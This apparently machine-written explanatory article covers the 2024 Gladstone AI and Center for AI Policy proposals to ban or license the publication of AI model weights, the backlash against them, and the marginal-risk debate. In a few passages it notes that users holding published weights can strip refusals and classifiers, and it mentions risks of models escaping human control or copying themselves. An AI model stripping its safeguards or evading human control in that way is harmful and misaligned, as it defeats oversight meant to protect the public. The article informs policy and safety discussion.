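# The backlash against proposals to ban or license the publication of AI model weights

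## The two proposals and the people who objected to them

In the spring of 2024, two small American groups proposed that the US government stop AI developers from freely publishing their most capable models, or make them ask permission first. In March, Gladstone AI, a company that briefs officials on AI, recommended that the authorities consider outlawing such publication. In April, the Center for AI Policy (CAIP), a Washington advocacy group, released a draft law that would require developers of high-risk models to get government permits. Congress enacted neither proposal, but software developers, venture investors, and free-market and civil-liberties groups attacked these and similar plans. The argument over who may release a powerful model was still going on in the summer of 2026.

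### What publishing the weights means

A language model consists of a fairly short program and a very long list of numbers, called weights, that the program uses to turn one piece of text into another. The weights start out more or less random, and training adjusts them repeatedly until the model's output improves. They contain nearly everything the model has learned, so whoever has them can run the model. Meta's Llama has billions of weights, all open to the public, as Wright (2024) explained in *Meta’s Dangerously Carefree AI Chief*. Producing weights takes a great deal of computing, but copying them is like copying any other large file.

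A company that keeps its weights private runs the model on its own servers, where it can screen customers' questions, block users, retrain the model or switch it off. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do this with their best models. Other developers publish their weights online. By July 2024 Meta, Google, Microsoft, Stability AI, Mistral, the Allen Institute for AI and EleutherAI had all done so for some of their models, though not always the most advanced ones, according to the NTIA, the US agency that advises the president on telecommunications policy. These are usually called open-weight models, which Nvidia's 2026 industry letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* defines as models that anyone can download, inspect, modify and run on their own machines. Many people also call them "open source", although their developers often keep the training data and code private.

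Safeguards are weaker once a model's weights are published. Developers train models to refuse certain requests, and on their own servers they can add classifiers, small models that screen incoming prompts and reject the suspicious ones. Someone who runs the model at home can leave the classifiers out. Fortune (2026) reported in July that, according to researchers, an attacker with the weights can always find an input that defeats the refusals. The Gladstone report had noted two years earlier how cheaply users could strip the safeguards from a model.

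A developer also cannot take back a model once its weights are public. If Meta deleted Llama from its website, the copies on other computers would still work. Edouard Harris, one of Gladstone's founders, told Time magazine (*U.S. Must Move ‘Decisively’ to Avert ‘Extinction-Level’ Threat From AI*) that a model which looks safe on release may prove dangerous later, and that by then "all you can do is just take the damage." In *On the Gladstone Report*, a long and mostly sympathetic review, Zvi Mowshowitz (2024), who writes a newsletter on AI, agreed that a model's good behaviour behind a company's servers is weak evidence of how it will behave once its weights are public. He added that if a clearly stronger model is already open, that is better evidence that one more release will do little harm, a point that objectors would emphasize much more.

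Advocates wanted a rule that applies before release because publishing weights is irreversible. A fine or a lawsuit afterwards may punish the developer, but it does not retrieve the file. Restricting publication in advance also made the proposals look like censorship to people who regard publishing software as a form of speech.

### Gladstone AI and the State Department contract

The brothers Jeremie and Edouard Harris founded Gladstone in 2021 with Mark Beall, a former Defense Department official. The brothers had previously run an AI company that went through the start-up programme Y Combinator. In GZERO's *Avoiding extinction*, Jeremie Harris said the founders started Gladstone because the release of OpenAI's GPT-3 in 2020 had persuaded them that AI would improve very fast and that the government needed warning. Officials at the early briefings tended to agree about the risk but say that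 it was another department's responsibility.

In late 2021 Gladstone's founders found a team that would take it on, inside the State Department's Bureau of International Security and Nonproliferation. The bureau also deals with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. In October 2022, a month before ChatGPT appeared, it invited bids for a study of AI risk. Gladstone, which then had four people, won the $250,000 contract. Gladstone spoke with more than 200 people, including government officials, AI company employees and outside experts. It delivered the report on 26 February 2024 and published it on 11 March, the day Time ran its exclusive.

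The vocabulary reflects the bureau's interests. In *Defense in Depth*, Harris, Harris and Beall (2024) compare the risks of AI to those of weapons of mass destruction, call the spread of models "proliferation", and end by proposing an international agency to verify compliance. Partners at the venture firm Andreessen Horowitz were still complaining about the comparison the following year, when Casado, Midha and Torenberg (2025) discussed in *The State of American AI Policy* why they thought people had wrongly equated open source with nuclear risk.

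Gladstone wanted Congress to outlaw training above a set amount of computing power and to require government permission for powerful models below it. It also urged the authorities to consider, "urgently", a ban on publishing the weights of powerful models, with jail as a possible penalty. The Decoder's *Banning open source AI models* left out the word "consider" and reported that Gladstone suggested a ban, "with jail time if necessary". Gladstone's executive summary mentions open models only once, as an example of how easily AI technology spreads.

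The State Department paid for the document but did not adopt it. The opening page carries a disclaimer that the views are the authors' alone. When The Washington Times (2024) asked about the findings in June, the department acknowledged "differing views in the AI community" about how urgent the danger was and promised to keep working on AI safety with other agencies. Most headlines used the phrase "government-commissioned", which was accurate but made the plan sound closer to official policy than it was.

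### CAIP and its model bill

CAIP had no government contract. It began in 2023 as an advocacy organisation whose founders wanted to put legislative text before Congress while most groups worried about catastrophic AI risk were still developing ideas. It registered its first lobbyist that December. On 9 April 2024 it announced the Responsible Advanced Artificial Intelligence Act, or RAAIA, in a press release headed *Model Legislation to Ensure Safer and Responsible Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2024). The bill would have created a federal agency to issue permits for the riskiest AI systems, including a permit to hold their weights, and would have given the government emergency powers to halt AI work. It did not ban open release outright, but it is unclear whether an open model could ever have met the conditions for a permit.

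By the time of the announcement, CAIP had held around 80 meetings on Capitol Hill about the draft, according to Jason Green-Lowe, its executive director. CAIP had not found a sponsor for it in Congress.

CAIP deliberately tied its bill, the *Responsible Advanced AI Act* (2024), to Gladstone's report. The bill's web page is dated 11 March, the day Gladstone went public with its report, and CAIP wrote there that the bill "corresponds to Line of Effort 4". This was the fourth of five lines in Gladstone's plan, and it called for a licensing agency and a set of liability laws. Both groups even named the agency the Frontier AI Systems Administration. Critics therefore had good reason to treat the two proposals as one programme, although the organisations were separate and CAIP noted that it did not agree with every suggestion in the report. Mowshowitz adds in his review that Gladstone had no funding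 from effective altruism, the philanthropic movement to which critics soon tied CAIP.

### The first reactions

Gladstone's report met a mixed reception, and some early sceptics doubted its political prospects more than its merits. Greg Allen, who directs an AI centre at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, told Time that the government was extremely unlikely to adopt the cap on training. He had some sympathy with the report's position on open models, but worried that the open-source community might simply move to Europe, beyond the reach of American law.

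William Falcon of Lightning AI, which makes tools for building models, compared banning open weights to book burning. Ben Brooks, one of the few early critics who worked through the text, objected that the computing-power thresholds for regulating a model were too low. One of Gladstone's authors replied in a comment on Mowshowitz's review that the thresholds were illustrations, not recommendations.

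The report also drew praise. Krietzberg's *Expert on government-commissioned AI threat report* quoted two supporters, the campaign group Control AI and Ed Newton-Rex of the nonprofit Fairly Trained. It also quoted the computer scientist David Bader, who found "a lot of hype" in the report but also several good policy ideas. The harshest line in the article, "There's no science in X risk", came from Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a former White House adviser, who had said it the year before about extinction risk in general.

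CAIP's bill drew harsher criticism, mostly from people who work on technology policy. Will Duffield of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, called it an "abjectly unconstitutional system of prior restraint", meaning that it would stop speech before publication instead of punishing it afterwards. Neil Chilson, head of AI policy at the Abundance Institute, which favours light regulation, called it the "most authoritarian piece of tech legislation" of his career. Matt Mittelsteadt, another policy analyst, criticised a clause asking courts to repair any unconstitutional part of the law instead of striking it out, as they normally would. Mowshowitz collected these posts in *RTFB*, a section-by-section reading of the bill, and thought the critics were raising a false alarm. He nonetheless accepted Chilson's objection to a provision that would have let the agency reissue a rule Congress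 had rejected, provided it changed one threshold by 20 percent.

Objections about open source also began on the day of the launch, when Neeraj Agrawal, a cryptocurrency commentator, posted that an AI safety group was trying to make open-source developers criminally liable. FXStreet (2024), a financial news site, reported the post and suggested that the bill had helped push down the prices of AI-themed crypto tokens, which is doubtful because bitcoin was falling too. It did not help CAIP that its communications director, Marc Ross, shared a summary on LinkedIn saying the bill would "clamp down on open-source models".

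Some weeks later, Chilson developed his attack in *The Authoritarian Side of Effective Altruism Comes for AI*, published in the libertarian magazine Reason. He now presented both the RAAIA and SB 1047, a California bill on the safety of the largest models, as products of effective altruism. He also charged that open-source projects would have to identify all their users. In a *Letter to the Editor of Reason Magazine*, Green-Lowe called this false because the RAAIA exempted open-source projects from application fees and told regulators to treat them fairly. This rebuttal is weak, since a project that pays no fee could still have to identify its users, and Mowshowitz read the bill as making knowledge of customers' identities a factor in granting a permit for weights.

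### Objections to regulation in general

Several of the best-known objectors appear not to have responded to either proposal. The main example is Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner and the most prominent scientist defending open models. He was Meta's chief AI scientist at the time (Fortune (2026) called him the company's former AI chief in May 2026). LeCun had dismissed the prophets of AI doom as "preposterous" by June 2023, when Fortune (2023) covered his views, nine months before Gladstone published its report. He also warned of regulatory capture, in which regulation ends up serving the firms it is supposed to restrain, but that warning, reported in The Decoder's *Meta's AI chief says OpenAI's and Google Deepmind's AI optimism is overblown*, concerned rules on AI research and development in general. The Decoder's article on the Gladstone report noted that a ban would hit Meta and described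 LeCun's view that open source makes AI safer, but it quoted no response from him.

The same is largely true of Andreessen Horowitz. Marc Andreessen, its co-founder, had argued in a 2023 essay that some of those calling for AI regulation were "bootleggers" who stood to profit from rules that would hold back their competitors. On 12 April 2024, three days after CAIP's announcement, the firm published Zemlin, Baker and colleagues (2024), *Making the Most of Open Source AI*. Despite the suggestive timing, the piece is about what openness means for AI and how businesses can use it. The firm's main campaign that year was against SB 1047.

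Civil-liberties and free-market groups were writing to the NTIA, which had asked for public comments on open models. The Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT 2024) set out the benefits of open models on 27 March and cautioned that the First Amendment might limit what the government could do about them. Thierer, of the R Street Institute, stressed that open models are a global, general-purpose technology. Gladstone's report addressed a different question for a different agency, but these comments bear on any ban, including the one it proposed. They are also more careful than most of what appeared on social media that spring.

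### Timeline, 2023 to 2026

- June 2023: LeCun and Andreessen were publicly rejecting warnings of AI catastrophe. CAIP started work the same year.
- 11 March 2024: Gladstone published its report.
- 9 April 2024: CAIP announced the RAAIA.
- 30 July 2024: The NTIA concluded that "current evidence is not sufficient" to justify restricting open weights, but told the government to keep watching and be ready to act. Fortune (2024) noted that JD Vance, then running for vice president, had backed open-source AI and accused big technology companies of seeking rules that would protect their position.
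- September 2024: Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047. Brice (2024), in *A16z’s Martin Casado says he doesn’t want to drive the AI regulation*, conversation anymore, described Andreessen Horowitz's part in the defeat as "a winning crusade".
- April 2025: The Center for AI Policy released a rewritten bill, the Responsible AI Act. The group closed later that year.
- June and July 2025: New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act, and the author of SB 1047 proposed amending SB 53, a California bill already introduced, to increase transparency requirements on the companies building the most advanced models. Carnegie Endowment (2025) attributed the emphasis on transparency partly to the controversy over SB 1047.
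- April 2026: Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with unprecedented hacking abilities. The Trump administration, which had been playing down the national security risks of AI, changed its tone, as Bullock (2026) recounted in *Congress Should Do Something*.
- June 2026: The White House issued an order providing for voluntary government previews of the most advanced models before release, which RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* took as a sign that access to AI was becoming a national security question.
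- August 2026: A new federal bill, the Frontier Act, and an open letter in favour of open weights were both under discussion, and Mowshowitz took up the two in *AI #179 Part 2*.

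## What the proposals would have banned

Lawmakers can keep a model's weights from the public in several ways, and only one is an explicit ban, although objectors often called the two proposals bans on open-source AI. Lawmakers can make it an offence to publish the weights of a powerful enough model. They can require a permit, which leaves publication legal for anyone who gets one. They can attach conditions to the permit that an open release cannot meet, such as the ability to switch the model off everywhere. This creates a de facto ban, because nobody can get permission to publish. Or they can leave publication legal but make the developer liable for harm that users do with the model, which may lead a cautious company never to publish.

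Advocates could truthfully say they did not want a ban while proposing conditions that would have much the same effect. Objectors have seen this risk in later rules too. *Banning Open Source AI Would Be A Mistake*, published in the newsletter Interconnects in June 2026, raised the concern that new federal measures could ban open source "inadvertently or intentionally". Inadvertent bans usually result from conditions or liability.

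### Gladstone's tiers

Gladstone sorted models by the computing used to train them, measured in FLOP, or single arithmetic operations. Harris and colleagues based the boundaries on what they call the "AI breakout timeline", the time someone would need to train a model from scratch that equals the best existing one. Government contingency planners would decide how much warning they needed, and regulators would set the thresholds to give them that much. In the report's worked example, the target was 18 months to train an equivalent of GPT-4, OpenAI's best model at the time, under worst-case assumptions.

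Mowshowitz set out the resulting tiers in his review of the report. Each begins at ten times the computing power of the one before.

- **Tier 1**, below 10^23 FLOP (a 1 followed by 23 zeros). Developers could presumably publish these models freely.
- **Tier 2**, from 10^23. Developers would have to check the model's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering dozens of school and university subjects. A score of 70 percent would move the model up to Tier 3.
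- **Tier 3**, from 10^24. Developers would need a licence and would have to protect the weights. Gladstone described a leak of such weights as irreversible and a possible risk to national security.
- **Tier 4**, from 10^25. Nobody would be allowed to train these models for now, because they might escape human control.

Mowshowitz read Tier 3 as ruling out open weights, because a developer cannot protect weights from theft and also publish them. He could not tell at what point in Tier 2 publication would become prohibited.

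Gladstone also wanted the authorities to consider a separate ban on publication, which for Tier 3 models would have added little to the licence conditions except the possible jail term. Critics who left out "consider" had some excuse, because the coverage began to drop the word in the article that broke the story. Time used it when first describing the proposal, but further down wrote of a "recommendation to outlaw the open-sourcing of advanced AI model weights". Edouard Harris did not object to that description in the interview, where he called the proposal "an extremely challenging recommendation to make" and said he and his colleagues had spent a long time looking for ways around it.

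Under Gladstone's plan, developers would also have owed the public a duty of care, which included safeguarding their weights. They would have faced strict liability, so victims could have won damages without proving carelessness. A developer below Tier 3 could have avoided strict liability by volunteering for Tier 3 and its licence. Anyone who wanted to keep a smaller model open would have had to accept that legal risk.

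Gladstone also suggested that the new agency could explore blocking the publication of research that makes training more efficient. Such research lets developers reach the same ability with less computing, so the models that stay below a fixed threshold get stronger every year. Gladstone conceded that blocking it might harm the American industry and prove unworkable, according to Time.

### The dispute over the numbers

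In 2024, Ben Brooks criticized the tiers, saying that Gladstone would start regulating models at far too low a level. He had a stake in the issue, as Stability AI, which publishes image and language models, named him as its head of public policy in its submission to the NTIA. He was a fellow at Harvard by the time of Brooks (2025). *Frontier AI Should Be Open-Source* made a broader argument, that keeping the best models behind paywalls could create "a new form of digital feudalism".

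Gladstone's licensing tier began at 10^24 FLOP, below the official thresholds of 2024. According to the law firm Fenwick's *The NTIA Report and California AI Bill*, President Biden's executive order on AI and California's SB 1047 both used 10^26 FLOP, while the European Union's AI Act classed models from 10^25 as posing systemic risk. The executive order only required developers to report to the government, not to obtain a license.

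Mowshowitz liked the general structure but thought the numbers were far too aggressive. GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT, fell in Tier 3, and he doubted that publishing its weights would do much harm. An outside estimate put GPT-4 at 2.1×10^25 FLOP, which made it a Tier 4 model, so Gladstone's example would have classed a product already on sale as too dangerous to build. According to Time, however, the report suggested setting the cap just above GPT-4 and Google's Gemini, which would have left the best models of early 2024 legal.

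Edouard Harris, who wrote Gladstone's reply under Mowshowitz's review, explained that the figures only showed how regulators could calculate consistent thresholds, and that Time had correctly presented its figure as an example. He said the field moved too fast for any fixed number to stay current. In the report's summary, Harris and colleagues likewise say that they expect regulators to set their own thresholds. They place the licensing agency in the long-term part of the plan, four or more years away, when a number based on GPT-4 would have been badly out of date.

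Mowshowitz accepted the correction but thought the disclaimer should appear wherever a reader might see the numbers in isolation. He added that people will treat an example as a proposal anyway, with some reason, so authors should choose figures they would be willing to see enacted. He suggested requiring closed weights from 10^25 at the very lowest, and more realistically from 10^26. He would not forbid training altogether below 10^27.

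Harris was right about what the report recommended, and most of Brooks's criticism concerned figures that Gladstone had not formally proposed. But the reply does not answer the main objection of open-source developers, who oppose having any threshold above which weights must stay private. Gladstone did recommend such a threshold, and setting it higher only means that models reach it in a later year.

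### The four permits in CAIP's bill

CAIP's bill, the RAAIA, also began with computing power, but relied on it less. By Mowshowitz's account, systems trained with less than 10^24 FLOP were initially "low-concern", and their developers had no duties. The developer of a "medium-concern" system, trained with 10^24 FLOP or more, would have to register a training plan in advance, test the system every month, and stop training and report to the agency if the system scored 80 percent on any of several listed benchmarks. A "high-concern" system had at least one capability that could pose major security risks, or had capabilities "at or very near the frontier of AI development". The agency would later define a fourth class for systems of extremely high concern.

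The RAAIA would have required permits only for high-concern systems, whatever their computing power, and a developer would have needed four permits. Crossing 10^24 FLOP would therefore not in itself have triggered a permit requirement, although Gladstone used the same number for its licensing tier.

- **Hardware.** This permit covered a particular collection of chips. An owner who substantially changed or added to it had to apply again.
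- **Training.** This covered one system, with its features declared in advance.
- **Weights.** This gave the right to possess one particular set of weights.
- **Deployment.** This covered the final version of a system and a specific set of users. A substantial change in either meant a new application.

A randomly chosen panel of three officials would score each application, normally within 60 days. If the panel refused, the developer could go to an appeal board and then to court. The bill exempted existing systems and offered a form of less than two pages for narrow uses such as weather forecasting and fraud detection. By 1 September each year, the head of the agency would have to review whether the thresholds for high concern were adequate, a wording that would mostly tighten the rules. Mowshowitz said the agency should also ask whether the thresholds were still necessary.

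The weights permit would have been hard to apply to an open release. Officials judging an application would consider how dangerous the weights were and whether the developer knew its customers' real identities, could prevent theft, and limited access to people with the proper permits. A developer that posts the weights on a public website has no customers to identify, and preventing theft no longer matters because anyone can download the file. If people need a permit to possess the weights of a high-concern model, everyone who downloads them needs one. The deployment permit raises the same difficulty, because anyone can use an open model.

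### Whether an open model could get a permit

Mowshowitz's main argument about open weights concerned the deployment criteria. He counted eight, of which he thought an open release would "utterly fail" five.

| What officials would consider | How an open release would do |
|---|---|
| Evidence that the system is "robustly aligned" (reliably behaves as intended) under plausible conditions | Fails, because users can retrain the model to behave differently |
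| A plan for traceability | Fails, because people copy the file without telling the developer |
| A plan to prevent use in places without adequate AI safety laws | Fails, because anyone can download it or pass it on |
| A plan to stop later changes, such as retraining or plug-ins, from adding risk | Fails, because users decide what to change |
| A plan to monitor the system and shut it down if needed | Fails, because it runs on other people's computers |
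| The danger that it could speed up AI development | Depends on the model |
| The danger that it could survive, copy itself or spread without human help | Depends on the model |
| Direct catastrophic risks, such as help with bioweapons or hacking | Depends on the model |

Mowshowitz concluded that if regulators took these criteria seriously, a high-concern model with open weights "must be illegal, period". Objectors were saying much the same, but he supports most of the bill's central ideas and meant this as a defence of it. He reasoned that officials class a system as high-concern because it may be very dangerous, and that any sensible precautions for such a system will include some that need continuing control, which developers deliberately give up when they release the weights. He thought the criteria were bad only if no large risk existed, and added that no open-weights advocate had ever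 shown him another way to reach the bill's aims.

The argument is strong, though perhaps slightly oversimplified. The bill called for scores but set no passing mark, an omission Mowshowitz himself criticised. A developer could fail five items and still pass if the agency gave enough weight to the other three. Several criteria also required a plan, and a company that checked identities before each download might get partial credit for traceability. If researchers found a way to make weights resist retraining, two more of the failures would become doubtful. The shutdown criterion is a firmer obstacle, because no developer can switch off a copy on a stranger's computer, and it is hard to imagine officials overlooking this in a system they had just classed as a possible threat to national security.

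CAIP had anticipated this problem in Section 8(k), which required the agency to decide on open systems by "fairly considering both the risks and benefits". The stated risk was that nobody might be able to withdraw an open system later found to be dangerous, and the stated benefit was the social value of voluntary, collaborative and transparent development. The clause also ruled out automatic determinations, so officials would have had to judge each open model on all the criteria. Mowshowitz found this laughable. He read much of the rest of the clause as dealing with releases that were not fully open, which suggests that a developer's best chance of a permit was to publish less.

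Still, the clause would have had some legal force. An agency that rejected every open model on principle would have broken it, and a developer could have argued this on appeal. But 8(k) did not indicate how much benefit would outweigh five failures. Officials are blamed for approving a dangerous model, while hardly anyone notices when they block a useful one, so officials instructed to be fair would probably still have refused, with careful written reasons. Green-Lowe's defence of the bill in Reason relied on this instruction and on the fee exemption for open-source projects, and neither would have helped a developer answer the question about shutdown.

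### Penalties and liability

Few of the RAAIA's criminal penalties directly concerned publication. The felonies, which carried 10 to 25 years in prison, included training a system after the agency had refused a permit, knowingly breaking a permit's conditions, knowingly making false statements in an application, and defying an order issued under the bill's emergency powers. Using or improving a frontier model without a permit was a misdemeanour, punishable by six months to a year in jail and a fine.

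The felony most relevant to open weights is breaking a permit's conditions. If the agency had let a company hold the weights of a high-concern model on condition that it kept them private, an executive who knowingly published them would have faced at least ten years in prison. A hobbyist who then downloaded the model and retrained it at home would have risked the misdemeanour. Mowshowitz noticed an odd incentive, since a developer who never asked for permission would face a lighter penalty than one who asked, was refused and went ahead. He thought the long sentences acceptable because prosecutors would have to prove knowledge or outright defiance.

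The bill's civil liability rules may have been the greater deterrent. Developers would have owed a duty of care and faced strict liability, with an exception for genuine errors, and both the government and private citizens could have sued them. Courts could have added punitive damages. Liability was also joint and several, so a victim could have collected the whole sum from any one of the parties responsible. If a fraudster retrained an open model and then vanished, the victims could have sued the company that published the model. The bill ruled out the defences that a model was open source or that nobody could have foreseen its misbehaviour.

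A company that runs its own model can limit such claims by blocking customers or withdrawing the product, but one that has published the weights stays exposed for as long as anyone uses them. The agency could also have required insurance, and insurers would have had to price the risk of a model that nobody can recall. Mowshowitz approves of liability in principle but thought CAIP had set it about as high as one reasonably could, and probably too high. He did not separately discuss its effect on open releases.

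### Three Llama models in both schemes

The thresholds are easier to judge against real models, whose training compute is commonly estimated as 6 × parameters × tokens. Parameters are essentially the weights, and tokens are the short pieces of text the model is trained on. For each token, training takes about six operations per parameter, two to make a prediction and four to work out how to adjust the parameters.

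The research group Epoch AI used this formula to estimate the training compute of DeepSeek-V2, a Chinese open-weight model from May 2024 that uses only some of its parameters for any one token. The model has 21 billion active parameters and was trained on 8.1 trillion tokens, which gives 1.02×10^24 FLOP, just above the 10^24 threshold in both schemes. If DeepSeek had stopped training about 2 percent sooner, the model would have fallen below the threshold.

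The same sum for three of Meta's models gives the following.

| Model | Parameters × tokens | Training compute | Gladstone's example tiers | RAAIA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B (July 2023) | 70 billion × 2 trillion | about 8×10^23 | Tier 2, publication uncertain | Low concern, free to publish |
| Llama 3 70B (April 2024) | 70 billion × 15 trillion | about 6×10^24 | Tier 3, weights stay private | Probably medium concern, monthly tests but no permit |
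| Llama 3.1 405B (July 2024) | 405 billion × 15.6 trillion | about 4×10^25 | Tier 4, no training at all | Probably high concern, four permits |

Llama 3 70B is a useful example of what the two groups were proposing, because Meta released it nine days after CAIP announced its bill. Under Gladstone's example numbers, Meta could not have published it. Under the RAAIA, Meta probably could have, after registering the training run and testing the model during training, unless the model reached 80 percent on one of the listed benchmarks. Describing the two proposals as one programme misses this difference. Mowshowitz's preferred threshold of 10^26 would have let Meta publish all three.

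It is harder to say whether the RAAIA would have required a permit for Llama 3.1 405B, because that depends on how close the model was to the frontier. In *Llama Llama-3-405B?*, Mowshowitz judged it weaker than the best models from OpenAI and Anthropic, though closer to them than earlier open models had been. LeCun, Meta's chief scientist, said its performance was "on par with the best closed models". If CAIP's bill had been law, officials could have cited his statement as evidence that Meta needed a permit.

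By 2026 open models had come even closer to American closed models, which the American Action Forum's *Rethinking the Open Source AI Debate* credits to Chinese releases such as DeepSeek and Kimi K3. Zhipu, another Chinese developer, released GLM 5.2 on 13 June, and the R Street Institute's *Model Panic* puts it within one percentage point of the leading American models. That figure is hard to interpret without knowing the test, and R Street opposes restrictions on open models. Even so, a model anywhere near that level would count as "very near the frontier" on an ordinary reading, and the RAAIA would class it as high-concern regardless of its training compute. In Gladstone's example it would fall in at least Tier 3, since 70 percent on MMLU is a low bar for a leading model in 2026, and its training compute would determine whether it reached Tier 4.

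Neither law could have stopped Zhipu from uploading the file in China. The RAAIA would have applied to Americans who ran it, since they would have been using a frontier model without a permit.

### Where the word "ban" was accurate

Neither proposal would have banned open-source AI in general. Developers publish many small models, and the groups behind the proposals did not want to stop them. Neeraj Agrawal's charge that CAIP would make open-source developers criminally liable was also too broad, although it would have been fair for someone who knowingly published a high-concern model in violation of a permit's terms.

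Gladstone proposed one outright ban, on training models above a set level of computing power. It did not specify the level, and the ban would have covered closed models too. Gladstone recommended that the government consider a ban on releasing powerful models' weights. Headlines that left out "consider" overstated this recommendation, but not by much, because the Tier 3 licence conditions would have kept those weights private anyway.

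The bill from the Center for AI Policy (CAIP) would have created a permit system, and no clause prohibited open source. For high-concern models, however, "de facto ban" is a fair description of its likely effect. A LinkedIn post by CAIP's communications director about clamping down on open-source models described the bill better than CAIP's press release, which did not mention open source. "Ban" is least accurate for Llama 3 70B and other medium-concern models, which would not have needed a permit, though their developers might still have hesitated to publish if the liability rules applied to them too.

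## Whether the risk of open weights justified a ban

Most developers who objected to restrictions accepted that somebody might misuse a powerful open model. They argued that the government needed evidence before it stopped anyone from publishing one, and that it did not have it. Their case, much of it set out in comments to the NTIA in March 2024, has four premises:

1. The government should restrict open weights only if they add to the harm people can already do.
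2. In 2024 the evidence of such added harm was thin.
3. Open weights benefit research, competition and security, and a ban would sacrifice those benefits.
4. Developers in other countries would publish powerful models anyway.

The point about foreign developers could almost be enough on its own to reject a ban. If people can download an equally capable foreign model, an American ban has drawbacks and prevents very little.

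### What marginal risk means

Objectors usually state the first premise in terms of marginal risk. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, define this as the extent to which open models raise the risk of intentional misuse beyond what closed models or existing technologies, such as web search, already allow. It is a subtraction:

marginal risk = expected harm if the developer publishes the weights − expected harm if it does not

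Suppose criminals using today's tools break into 100 companies a year, and a newly published model would raise that number to 103. The model's marginal risk is the three additional break-ins a year, not all 103. If companies also used the model to repair their software and prevented five break-ins a year, the marginal risk would be minus two.

Whether the risk justified a ban depends heavily on what open weights are compared with. In its report *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), the NTIA counted a risk as marginal, or additional, only if it was greater for open weights than for closed ones, greater for large general-purpose models than for smaller models and tools such as search engines, and greater for future open models than for those already public.

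If a release is judged only by the risk it adds to that of models already public, then once one developer has published a dangerous model, a second of equal ability has almost no marginal risk. A series of developers, each slightly ahead of the last, could all pass this test while the total danger kept rising. The NTIA cautioned that the existence of unsafe open models does not make it wise to distribute another.

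### A worked example: finding flaws in software

Kapoor and colleagues proposed six steps for analysing marginal risk and applied them to automated vulnerability detection, the use of software to find exploitable flaws in other software.

1. **Identify the threat.** Hackers, small groups or states use a model to find flaws they can attack.
2. **Describe the existing risk.** Attackers already have fuzzers, which feed a program strange inputs until it crashes, and free toolkits such as Metasploit. They need only one flaw, while defenders must close them all.
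3. **Describe the existing defences.** Companies layer their protections, run the same tools on their own code and pay outsiders who report bugs.
4. **Look for evidence of added risk.** The researchers knew of no case in which attackers had successfully used an open model this way. They also doubted that closed models were much safer, because a provider can hardly distinguish a criminal looking for flaws from a security tester.
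5. **Ask how easily defenders could respond.** Language models had already extended the reach of one popular fuzzer, and Google was using them to explain malware.
6. **State the assumptions.** Defenders keep better access to the best tools and invest in using them, and the balance between attack and defence does not shift dramatically as models improve.

Kapoor and colleagues concluded that the marginal risk was low at the time. Following the same steps, they reached the opposite conclusion about faked sexual images of real people. Open image models let people without skill make pictures of a particular person, many run on a phone or laptop, and users can easily get around the guardrails. The NTIA noted that the models behind such images are far smaller than the ones its inquiry covered. The best-documented marginal risk of 2024 therefore came mostly from models that Gladstone and CAIP were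 not trying to restrict.

Kapoor and colleagues reviewed seven studies of misuse and found the risk analysis incomplete in six. They considered those six insufficient to show an increase in risk, but did not call them wrong. They also acknowledged that their framework cannot account for dangers nobody has thought of yet, and they left out scenarios in which AI escapes human control, one of Gladstone's main reasons for wanting limits. Several of the 25 authors worked for organisations that publish or host open models, including Meta, Hugging Face and GitHub.

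### The case GitHub and the Abundance Institute made

GitHub (2024), the main site for sharing open-source code, cited that paper when it told the NTIA that the available evidence "does not substantiate government restrictions". GitHub separated reckless use, such as deploying a flawed model in a hospital, from malicious use. It argued that open weights add no risk in reckless use and may reduce it because users can inspect the model. But it conceded that open weights add some risk in malicious use.

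It then asked who would benefit from open weights. States can train powerful models themselves, so open weights give them little, but an open model might help terrorists, criminals and individuals, who often cannot train their own. GitHub wanted analysts to trace every step such people must complete before they do harm, and noted that a cyberattack lacks the physical stage that makes weapons hard to build. The evidence has since changed most on cyberattacks.

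Chilson and Whitehair (2024), of the Abundance Institute, argued more broadly in *Public Interest Comment* that the NTIA should presume openness beneficial because open-source software has been so successful. They cited one study that found open-source code in 96 percent of the code bases examined and another that valued such software at more than $8 trillion. Their institute was building its own tools on Mixtral, an open French model, which was cheap and meant they didn't have to depend on companies whose policies they might criticise. They argued that the law should punish harmful uses afterwards, as it does with electricity, where nobody limits power generation to stop people from burning down their houses.

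The comparison with open-source software holds for cost and competition but less well for safety. Programmers can read source code and repair it, but nobody can yet read a model's weights this way, and releasing an improved version does not replace the copy an attacker has kept. Punishing misuse afterwards works when the police can find the culprit and a court can repair the damage, which is doubtful if the culprit is a hacker abroad and impossible if the misuse causes an epidemic.

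The benefits of open weights are well supported, with some limits. Researchers need weights for several kinds of safety work, and hospitals and banks can run an open model without sending confidential data to anyone else. Kapoor and colleagues add that some research also requires the training data, which developers often withhold, and that open models are unlikely to make the AI chip market less concentrated.

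### What the NTIA decided

After receiving 332 comments, the NTIA concluded in July 2024 that the evidence was insufficient either to justify restrictions on open weights or to rule them out in the future. Objectors could therefore cite the finding against immediate restrictions, but not against later ones.

The agency's reasons varied by type of harm. For biological, chemical and nuclear weapons, it found that no current model, open or closed, gave more help than the internet, and that a weapon-maker would still need materials, equipment and skill. It thought better reasoning or specialised training data might change this. For cyberattacks, it called the marginal risk unclear. Hacking tools had been getting easier to obtain for years, and the largest near-term effect might be on phishing, the use of fraudulent messages to steal passwords. It cited a case in which Meta's Llama 2 may have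 helped attackers steal employees' login details.

In its chapter *Restrict the Availability of Model Weights For Dual-Use Foundation Models*, the NTIA also listed drawbacks of restrictions. Outsiders would find it harder to examine advanced models, safety research would slow, and investment might move abroad. Some commenters thought the First Amendment protected publication. The risks would persist despite U.S. restrictions if other capable countries did not impose similar limits.

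The NTIA advised the government to collect evidence, build its own expertise and measure how long open models take to match closed ones. It did not recommend leaving the matter to the market, because officials would then understand the risks less well. If the danger grew, the government could respond with measures that included limits on access. The NTIA admitted that under this plan the government might get evidence strong enough to justify a restriction only after someone had released the dangerous model.

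### The advocates' reply

Advocates of restrictions argue that wrongly permitting a release is a permanent mistake, because a government cannot retrieve the copies, whereas a release it wrongly delays can go ahead a month later. They therefore consider it unreasonable to demand the same proof before acting against either mistake. The requirement to show marginal risk also puts the burden of proof on regulators, who cannot observe the effects of an open release until it has happened.

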